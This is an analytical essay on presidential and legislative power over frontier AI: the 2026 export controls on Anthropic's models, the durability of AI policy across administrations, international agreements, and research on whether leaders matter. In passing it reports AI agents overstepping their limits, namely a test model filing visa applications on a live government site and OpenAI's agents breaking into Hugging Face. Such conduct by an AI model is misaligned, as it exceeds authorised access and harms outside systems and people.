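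*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

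On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had promised in return, among other things, to give government partners early access to models with new capabilities in security-sensitive areas and to quickly share methods of getting around its safeguards. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove 2026). Other developers can learn little from that phrase about what they would have to do.

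The legal basis for the letter looks weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Lutnick also restricted people from every country by relying on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia.

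The department could reply that it needs to control the answers themselves. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. The department could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on the distillation argument because the rules do not treat the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

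In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but one chamber's vote is not the will of Congress in Jackson's sense, and legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

A court may never settle the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

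### Is the arrangement voluntary?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, contrasts it with Biden's "top-down" regulation and says the government is working "hand-in-hand" with industry. This description is legally fair, because a developer that refused to take part would break no rule and the order doesn't mention a penalty.

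The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a longstanding opponent of Trump, but it bases its case mainly on what happened to OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it.

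This is good evidence that OpenAI delayed a release because officials asked it to, but weaker evidence that it acted out of fear. The company said the delay was the best way to reach a wider release and that it wanted to help work out a process for future models. Still, any developer that considered refusing would have had the letter to Anthropic in mind.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling chokepoints, and that early access to frontier models could become another. Political scientists use "chokepoint" for a place in a network that others have to pass through, such as a payment system, so whoever controls it can decide who gets access. The essay describes more of a bargain than a threat, because the largest companies might welcome this arrangement. They would help write the rules and choose the trusted partners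 while smaller rivals waited. The essay also corrects a common misreading of the order's 30 days, which end with release to trusted partners. The order sets no date by which the public must get access.

Both analyses could be right, since companies may join for the advantages and stay because leaving looks dangerous. The present arrangement differs from ordinary licensing, in which a company can read the criteria, expect an answer by a deadline and appeal a refusal. It gives a president less formal power over releases than licensing would, but more discretion. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It gives no evidence that anyone has planned this.

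Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set by statute. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two House members, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. There would be less need for such a bill if the president already had a clear power to shut down a dangerous model.

### Staff and lawsuits

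Officials can use these powers well only if they know which models are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* claims that in 2025 only "a handful of individuals" in the government understood what was happening in AI. That claim is an impression rather than a count, and it comes from people who want the government to do more, but the June letter is partly consistent with it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the fault, and the warning had reportedly come from Amazon, an Anthropic investor.

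Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, denied in Congress that a phone call had prompted the letter. According to S&P Global, he said the government makes its own assessments, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, carries them out. A president with too few people able to test a new model would in practice have to choose between trusting the developer and trusting its competitors.

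Companies can sue, and Anthropic has done fairly well in court against the Pentagon. But it waited about a month for a temporary block and six months for a ruling, whereas the controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. An administration could delay a release for several weeks on doubtful legal grounds and lift the restriction before a judge decided anything.

Export controls are also harder to challenge in court than most government decisions. Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue agencies, so a company generally has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their authority. A company may prefer to negotiate instead. Anthropic complied with the June letter and left it to a customer to sue.

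Delays of a few weeks make little difference if AI develops over decades. In a fast takeoff they could matter, and c would be higher than the court rulings suggest. A president who wanted a lasting rule would have more difficulty, because a company that did sue might win while the rule was still needed.

### Stopping a release and steering research

In June the government showed that it could remove a frontier model from the market within hours. It has shown much less ability to decide what companies develop or whether they develop it.

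The difference matters because a developer can keep a model to itself and use it to build the next one. Under the June order, the 30 days of access come before a release to outsiders, so a company that follows the framework but has no plans to release a model has no deadline for offering access. If the decisive systems are ones that automate AI research, they might do most of their work inside the company before anyone else can use them. A president who only controlled releases could protect hospitals and banks from a hacking tool but would have little influence over the takeoff.

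Some existing powers affect research, though crudely. The June letter covered foreign employees, so it barred some of Anthropic's researchers from the company's best models. Rozenshtein points out that these might include the people needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. The ban on contractors might have cut off the company's computing power if it had survived. These measures could slow a company down, but they wouldn't make it study safety or train a different kind of model.

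For that, a president would need money or the power to compel work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president force companies to accept contracts, and so bring AGI development into one government-controlled project. This is possible, but a priority contract for masks is a much smaller demand than an order for a company's researchers to join a state project. The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property. Truman's lawyers considered that procedure too slow for the steel dispute, and Congress has since let it lapse, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today would have weaker statutory support than Truman had.

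A president is more likely to gain influence over AI companies gradually, through contracts, security rules, early access to models and the threat of restrictions, while the companies stay privately owned. Some commentators call this soft nationalisation. The events of June partly fit the term. Officials saw models early and helped decide who could use them, but they don't seem to have chosen what Anthropic or OpenAI trained next.

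A president can also have the government buy a share of a company. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, using money that Congress had already approved for other purposes. Frontier AI developers have no comparable federal grants to convert into shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies, with the returns going into a fund that pays citizens, but a purchase or seizure on that scale would need approval from Congress.

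The president's limited power over research would matter most in an agreement with China to slow AI development. The president could negotiate the agreement without Congress and already has the means to restrict chip exports. But to keep its side, the US government would have to stop companies from starting large training runs for their own use, on chips and in data centres they already own. Unless the companies agreed, the president would have to rely on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which no president has used in this way.

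## What changes in AI policy when a government changes, and what survives?

A president can undo most of a predecessor's executive actions on AI without Congress. When Joe Biden left office in January 2025, he had a full set of AI policies in place, and Donald Trump had promised to cancel the main one. That handover is the best test so far of how much survives a change of government. It is evidence about d, the chance that a rival would choose differently, and about the part of c that depends on whether a choice lasts.

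### From Biden to Trump

By late 2026 the main federal measures had fared as follows.

| Instrument | Date | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls on China | October 2022, tightened in 2023 and 2024 | Trump kept them but allowed more sales |
| Biden's executive order on AI (EO 14110) | 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Trump's officials kept it and renamed it twice |
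| Guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | March and September 2024 | The White House replaced it in April 2025 but kept much of the content |
| Rule requiring developers to report on large models | Proposed September 2024 | Never took effect; the administration withdrew it in December 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply |
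| Trump's order against state AI laws (EO 14365) | 11 December 2025 | Still in force, but overrides no state law by itself |

Trump removed the duties that Biden had placed on developers. A proposed rule, since withdrawn, would have made the reports required by Biden's order a regular obligation. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* links the rule's withdrawal to large donations that AI executives made to Trump's super PAC during 2025. The donations probably explain little, because Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order well before any of them were made.

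The AI Safety Institute, a small group in the federal standards agency NIST, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The renamed center kept testing models. By October 2026 its name had changed again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

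The guidance for agencies also changed less than one might expect. In a January 2025 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership*, the White House attacked "ideological bias" in AI and promised to revise earlier policy. But the new guidance still required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a list of its uses of AI, and test systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. It dropped Biden's separate requirements on discrimination and put more weight on adopting AI quickly.

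Trump kept the structure of the controls on chip sales to China but changed his mind about which chips to allow. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. In July it let them resume, and in December it approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Policy changed more sharply for most other countries. Biden's diffusion rule would have capped how many advanced chips they could buy. Trump's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) instead set up a programme in July that uses federal financing to promote exports of American AI, according to AGORA's summary.

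### The order against state AI laws

EO 14365 was an attempt to stop states from regulating AI when Congress had not acted, and it reversed none of Biden's policies. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and directed agencies to consider restricting grants to states that had them. The compliance company Secure Privacy notes that the order leaves alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

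The order named only one law, Colorado's AI Act, which banned algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. By July Colorado had repealed the law, though a new federal proposal still targeted it, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law in August 2025, before Trump signed the order.

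In October the Justice Department merged the task force into a larger one that also covers criminal misuse of AI. The larger task force took over the original's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has had three prime ministers since it began testing frontier models. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Labour won the July 2024 election under Keir Starmer and kept the institute, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump took office. The timing suggests that the American election influenced the name more than the British one did. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its American counterpart's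 at $10 million.

The summits also continued, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but with less emphasis on safety. At Bletchley, Sunak had persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, Starmer's government and Trump's refused to sign the summit's statement.

Britain's change of governing party has so far not produced a law on the most powerful AI models. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had thought it too early to legislate. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop these models, but no bill appeared under Starmer, and there was still no movement under Andy Burnham, who replaced him in 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

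Burnham, the Labour prime minister, changed the tone in late November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he warned of AI that could improve itself without human direction, set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. He was responding partly to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and partly to a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026), founded by a Conservative, advised on growing risks.

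The institute's work also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but reversed that request in October 2026, according to a *Telegraph* report carried in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. British governments had protected the institute's funding and staff but could not guarantee that it would have models to test.

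### New leaders and new events

The repeal of Biden's AI order is an unusually clear case of an election changing policy. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign and carried it out on his first day in office, though the technology had not changed since the day before. Kamala Harris would almost certainly have kept the order.

In 2026, AI policy changed without a change of president. Trump spent 2025 lifting rules, but by June 2026 his officials wanted access to models before release and had forced one off the market. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), called Trump's June executive order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The main cause of the order was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved unusually good at hacking. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, interviewed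 by Tews in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, traces the order to this "Mythos moment". According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Vice President JD Vance warned technology executives that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water treatment plants.

Events still left the president a lot of choice. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him that morning. Others in Trump's coalition favored the opposite course. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory tests.

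Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who recount this in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concluded that voluntary cooperation was the most this administration would accept. The Commerce Department proved them wrong within three weeks by imposing a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June. Their other conclusion, that policy depended on whom the president had spoken to last, has held up better.

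Policy on government access to AI models before release changed at least as much within Trump's term as it did between Biden and Trump. Biden required reports on safety tests and had voluntary testing agreements. Trump ended the reporting requirement and kept the agreements, then added tests overseen by the National Security Agency and a licence requirement that lasted 18 days. Biden never took a released model off the market. AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his measures worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin (2026), who relays Politico's reporting in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*.

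Something similar happened with incident reports. In October 2026, ten months after the administration withdrew the reporting rule, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic had just revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But the government's first publication on the subject was a list of voluntary practices.

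Trump has moved much less on binding law. In September 2026 he and six technology companies signed a 308-word voluntary accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies have since promised to appoint outside auditors by the end of the year and convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027. David Robinson, until recently a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

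So Trump returned to some of Biden's aims once the danger was easy to see, but still rejected most of his methods. This suggests that d is smaller for security than for other parts of AI policy, and that it shrinks as risks become visible. But more than 16 months passed between the repeal of Biden's order and the order of June 2026. Under Harris, a reporting duty would probably have been in force when Mythos appeared, unless a court had struck it down. How much the gap mattered depends on whether any decisive choices were made during it.

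### Why some measures last

A rule lasts longest when Congress has written the rule itself into a statute. Trump's order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but only in "non-statutory documents", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order defines the new term using the same definition as Biden's order, which comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Trump needs Congress to change that definition, and he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a proposal, as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

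A statute protects a policy much less when it leaves the president free to drop it. The law behind the chip controls lets a president restrict exports to China but doesn't require it. Those controls have lasted mainly because both parties regard China as a rival. A measure that survives because either candidate would have kept it is evidence of a low d.

Independent agencies used to give policy some protection from changes of government because their commissioners serve fixed terms, but that protection has weakened. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to Trump.

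An independent source of funding can protect an agency, but its leaders may refuse the money. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on yearly votes. In 2025 the bureau's leadership announced that it would stop requesting the money. About nine months after states sued, a federal court in Oregon ruled that the bureau had to request it, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The AI testing centre has less legal protection, because no statute sets out its duties or guarantees its budget. It has survived because successive officials found it useful.

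State laws are harder for a president to remove. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at preemption in that autumn's defence bill also failed. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) describes Executive Order 14365 as a stopgap after these defeats, which even its supporters expected a statute to replace. Until Congress passes that statute, states can keep enforcing each law unless a court blocks it (Mondaq, *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*). California's law on frontier models has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

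That makes state law hard for the federal government to undo, though the state's own legislature can still undo it, as Colorado showed. A law that survives can also achieve little. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

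Voluntary standards can outlast governments because companies build their procedures, contracts and training around them. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 under Barack Obama, and revised it in 2018 under Trump and in 2024 under Biden. The incident practices that Trump's officials issued in October 2026 build on the 2024 version. No president had much to gain from replacing the framework. A standard that slowed developers down would be less likely to last, because they would have a reason to drop it once officials stopped asking for it.

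### International agreements

An international agreement has to survive elections at home as well as changes in the other countries. Four well-known agreements have a mixed record.

| Agreement | Approval in the United States | When it applied to the United States | How that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | Senate, 93 to 6 | December 1994 to December 2009 | Reached its end date |
| New START | Senate, 71 to 26 | February 2011 to February 2026 | Reached its end date, after Russia had suspended it |
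| Iran nuclear agreement | President alone | January 2016 to May 2018 | Trump withdrew |
| Paris Agreement | President alone | November 2016 to November 2020, and February 2021 to January 2026 | Trump withdrew twice |

The Iran agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It lasted 28 months before a new president, Trump, withdrew from it. Biden wanted to restore it when he took office, but by then Iran had gone far beyond the limits, and the talks failed.

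Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and then had to wait another year after giving it. Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. The agreement continued because nearly every other country stayed. An agreement between only the United States and China would end as soon as either left.

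The two START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and each lasted 15 years. But New START nearly ended early, because it was due to expire on 5 February 2021 and Trump's first administration had not agreed an extension with Russia. Biden agreed one two days before the deadline, so even this treaty depended at that point on who had won an election. Two years later, during the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, a change that no election caused.

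The Senate must approve a treaty, but it doesn't decide whether the United States stays in it. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the one banning medium-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Perhaps treaties last longer than other agreements mainly because an agreement that can win two thirds of the Senate already has support in both parties. If so, forcing an unpopular agreement through the Senate would not make it last as long, but the vote would still be a useful test of whether an agreement was likely to last.

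### An AI agreement for a decade

A ten-year agreement has to survive two or three US presidential elections. To have an 80 percent chance of surviving three, its chance of ending at each one can be at most about 7 percent, because 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.8. The agreements with Iran and on climate did far worse than this. The calculation also leaves out any risk that China withdraws.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), uses the START and Iran examples to argue that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Plan A is a scenario by the AI Futures Project that runs to 2040. In it the United States and China move almost all their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. The blog has three other reasons for not waiting longer:

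- Each side might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips. The project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous models may eventually run on computers small enough to hide anywhere.
- A long delay leaves more time for disasters that AI might have helped to prevent, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

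The scenario is a weak guide to whether an agreement could survive American elections, because it assumes that the United States makes only good choices and that China cheats whenever cheating would benefit it. An agreement signed in the late 2020s would have to survive at least the elections of 2032 and 2036 before the scenario ends, and either might bring in a president who had campaigned against it.

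Some features of older agreements could help an AI agreement survive a change of government. A long notice period for withdrawal, as in the Paris Agreement, can keep an agreement in force past the next election. A long initial term would avoid the kind of expiration deadline that nearly ended New START. Shared inspections might also discourage a president from leaving, since the United States would then know less about what China was doing. Congress would probably have to pass a law to stop American companies from starting large training runs, and a later president could not repeal that law alone. These measures would help little if either major American party made leaving the agreement a central campaign promise.

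### The case for rules that are easy to reverse

Lasting rules can also prolong mistakes, and nobody understands frontier AI well enough to be sure of getting the rules right. The threshold for models in Biden's order counted only the computing power used in training. Developers then found they could also make models much more capable by letting them reason longer before answering. A president can correct such a threshold with a new order, while a statute might keep it in place for years.

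Either side of the debate can use the argument for durable laws, because durability helps whoever legislates first. Had the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws passed in 2025, it would have stayed in place until 2035 unless Congress repealed it, whatever anyone learned from Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face. Supporters of strict regulation should therefore be careful about praising durability in general.

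Frazier and Rozenshtein counter that without a settled process, governments improvise under pressure and tend to overreach. They also think banks and hospitals may hesitate to adopt new models if they can't tell how risky those models are. The licence requirement on Anthropic's models, which came less than three weeks after their article, fits their first argument well.

A law can also combine the two approaches by fixing who must report and letting an agency adjust the technical thresholds. California's law goes partway by requiring a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, but the legislature still has to enact them.

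The case for reversible rules is strongest where the effects of a mistake can also be reversed. If a reporting duty turns out to be useless, dropping it does little harm. But if one president allows sales of advanced chips to a rival, a later president who stops the sales cannot get the chips back. A policy that is easy to change may therefore still have permanent effects.

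## Do individual leaders change outcomes, or do circumstances?

We can't learn how much Biden or Trump mattered by comparing their AI policies, since they faced different AI models and different crises. All comparisons between leaders have this problem, because the state of a country affects both who comes to power and what happens afterwards. For example, American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, so two-term presidents would tend to have better growth figures than one-term presidents even if no president had any effect on growth.

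To get round this, researchers look for natural experiments, cases in which something close to chance decided who held office.

### The case for circumstances

In social science, a structural view is one on which circumstances matter far more than leaders. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken trace this view to Marx, who thought leaders choose from options that history has already fixed, and to Tolstoy, who thought leaders had hardly any influence.

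More recent versions rest on particular constraints. In the median voter model, two candidates who care only about winning both move to the position of the voter in the middle, so it makes no difference who wins. A president who strays too far from their party may also lose its votes in Congress. Rivalry between states may matter even more for AI. A government that lets a rival get far ahead in weapons puts its own security at risk, so any leader may feel bound to keep up. Competition for the median voter and rivalry between states would both lead opposing candidates to make similar choices (a small d), while a hostile Congress would keep the winner's choice from taking effect (a small c).

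The sociologist Max Weber thought individual leaders could matter a great deal, but mainly where bureaucracy and custom did not constrain them.

### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken tested these views on leaders who died of illness or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They had enough data for 57 deaths since the Second World War. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

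Growth goes up and down anyway, so the test is whether it changed more around a death than it normally did in that country. Jones and Olken's measure of this, J, equals 1 if leaders make no difference. It came out at 1.31, which means that the variance of the change in growth was 31 percent higher than usual. From J one can work out the size of the effect:

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (about 6 percentage points), T is the five years, and θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to growth. θ comes out at about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16 percent richer after a decade. The formula assumes that a new leader's quality is unrelated to the old one's, so the true effect is larger if successors tend to resemble their predecessors.

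If leaders made no difference, changes this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time on one of the study's tests and 2 percent on the other, so the evidence that leaders matter is good but not overwhelming.

Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Among the autocrats, the effect was clear in the nine cases without political parties and undetectable where parties existed, as Weber would have predicted. In China, the most familiar example, the economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent a year after his death.

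The study is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who is president of the United States. With only 22 deaths, J would have had to exceed about 1.54 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If growth in democracies were as erratic as in the whole sample, the test would have detected a true effect of 2 points a year only about half the time. Growth in democracies is usually steadier, which makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an effect of one point.

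Even with more data, deaths in office would tell us little about d. When the leader of a democracy dies, the successor usually comes from the same party, whereas an election can replace the whole party in power. In the United States, the successor is also someone the dead president had picked as a running mate.

Later studies disagree about democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested how well the identity of a country's leader accounts for its growth, then repeated the test a thousand times with the order of the leaders shuffled. The real order accounted for growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and that the effect of having a leader one standard deviation above average is also 1.5 points of growth. They found little evidence of an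 effect in countries that had always been democracies. They suggest that democracies may choose leaders of more similar quality, in which case leadership could matter there without showing up in the data.

By contrast, Berry and Fowler report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that the effects of leaders varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. But *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. So even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones did.

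Berry and Fowler's results for American governors may be more relevant to AI policy. They found that the choice of governor explained roughly a fifth of the variation in state revenue and federal aid, but found little evidence that governors affected income or employment. Similarly, a president may be able to decide whether developers must report safety tests but have little influence over when transformative AI arrives.

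### Assassinations

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken turned from growth to political institutions, comparing assassination attempts on leaders that succeeded with ones that failed. Attempts are more common in a crisis, but once somebody has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader dies. In 1939, a bomb that would probably have killed Hitler exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after he left. He had left early because bad weather forced him to take a train instead of flying.

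The 2007 version of the study covers 298 assassination attempts since 1875, of which 59 killed the leader. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and the difference was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. Small conflicts got worse after a successful assassination, while there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner.

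The comparison alone can't show whether killing an autocrat helps democracy or whether an autocrat who survives becomes more repressive. Jones and Olken's more speculative analysis suggests it is mostly the former. Either way, something as small as a change in the weather can affect how a country is governed for a decade. This is hard to reconcile with Tolstoy's view, though the same accident seems to matter much less in a democracy.

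### Close elections between rival parties

To learn how much the winning party matters, we need cases in which chance decided between rival parties. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) examined 915 elections to the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48 and 52 percent of the two-party vote. Districts that a Democrat barely won were much like districts that a Republican barely won, so differences in how their representatives later voted were probably due to party.

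Democrats who barely won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who barely won on the 0-to-100 scale a liberal campaign group uses to rate members' votes. If the median voter model were right, the gap would have been close to zero.

Candidates might still moderate their positions somewhat when they are electorally weak. To test this, Lee and colleagues looked at the next term. A party that had barely won a seat was 48 percentage points more likely to win it next time than a party that had barely lost it. If this advantage alone explained the difference in how the seat's representatives voted in the next term, the difference would be 0.48 times the 47.6-point gap between the parties, or about 22.8 points. If candidates also moderated when they were weak, it would be larger. The actual difference was 21.2 points, so there was no sign of moderation. Voters chose between two fixed positions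 and did not pull either candidate towards the centre.

*A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button 2018) reproduces the original results with newer methods and elections up to 2012. *How Do Voters Matter?* instead uses changes in district boundaries, and finds that representatives vote further to the left when their districts become more Democratic. Voters therefore seem to have some influence on how representatives vote, but far too little to make the parties alike.

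A House member, though, is one of 435 and can vote for a bill without having to make it work. The results look very different for mayors, who have to run a city. *Do Political Parties Matter?* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2009) compared American cities where a Democrat had narrowly won with those where a Republican had. The mayor's party made no difference to the size of city government, how it divided its spending, or crime rates. The best-supported explanation was competition between neighbouring towns. If a mayor raises taxes too far or lets services decline, households and businesses can move a few miles away.

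Newer studies of mayors disagree about whether party matters. Ferreira and Gyourko (2023), in *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, again found no effect of party, this time on housing construction. But de Benedictis-Kessner, Jones and Warshaw (2023) applied the same method to 3,248 mayoral elections and found that Democratic mayors increased the building of multifamily housing. Dippel (2019), in *Political Parties Do Matter in U.S. Cities ... For Their Unfunded Pensions*, found that pension benefits for city workers grew faster under Democratic mayors while the payments to fund them fell behind.

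The pension result makes sense if competition constrains leaders mainly when a policy's harm is visible soon. Residents are unlikely to move because of a bill due in 20 years. If the same holds for countries, rivalry with China would leave a president little freedom over how fast American AI develops, since falling behind would be obvious. A president would have more freedom over safety, since neglect might do no visible harm for years. This is only an analogy, but it fits the record so far. Trump and Biden both kept chip controls on China, yet disagreed about reporting requirements for developers.

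### New, urgent and secret decisions

These studies are all about ordinary government, such as budgets and policing, where laws, agencies, party positions and voters' existing opinions limit what a leader can do. Parties may not yet have a position on a new technology. In an emergency, a leader may not have time to ask Congress, and if the matter is secret, voters and most officials can't object because they don't know about it. A leader's own beliefs might therefore matter most when a decision is new, urgent and secret.

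The decision to use the atomic bomb was all three, and the presidency changed hands by chance less than four months before the bombing. Franklin Roosevelt died of a stroke on 12 April 1945, when Harry Truman had been vice president for 82 days. Truman had known nothing about the project to build the bomb, according to *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025), a summary of research by the historian Alex Wellerstein. He got his first long briefing on 25 April from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

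### What Roosevelt had already settled

*Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein 1975) argues that Roosevelt had made most of the important choices about the bomb before Truman took office. Roosevelt approved a major research effort in October 1941 and treated the bomb from the start as a legitimate weapon. At Quebec in August 1943, he and Winston Churchill agreed that neither would use it against a third country, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. In June 1944 they agreed to seek control of the world's uranium and thorium. Both agreements excluded the Soviet Union, then an ally.

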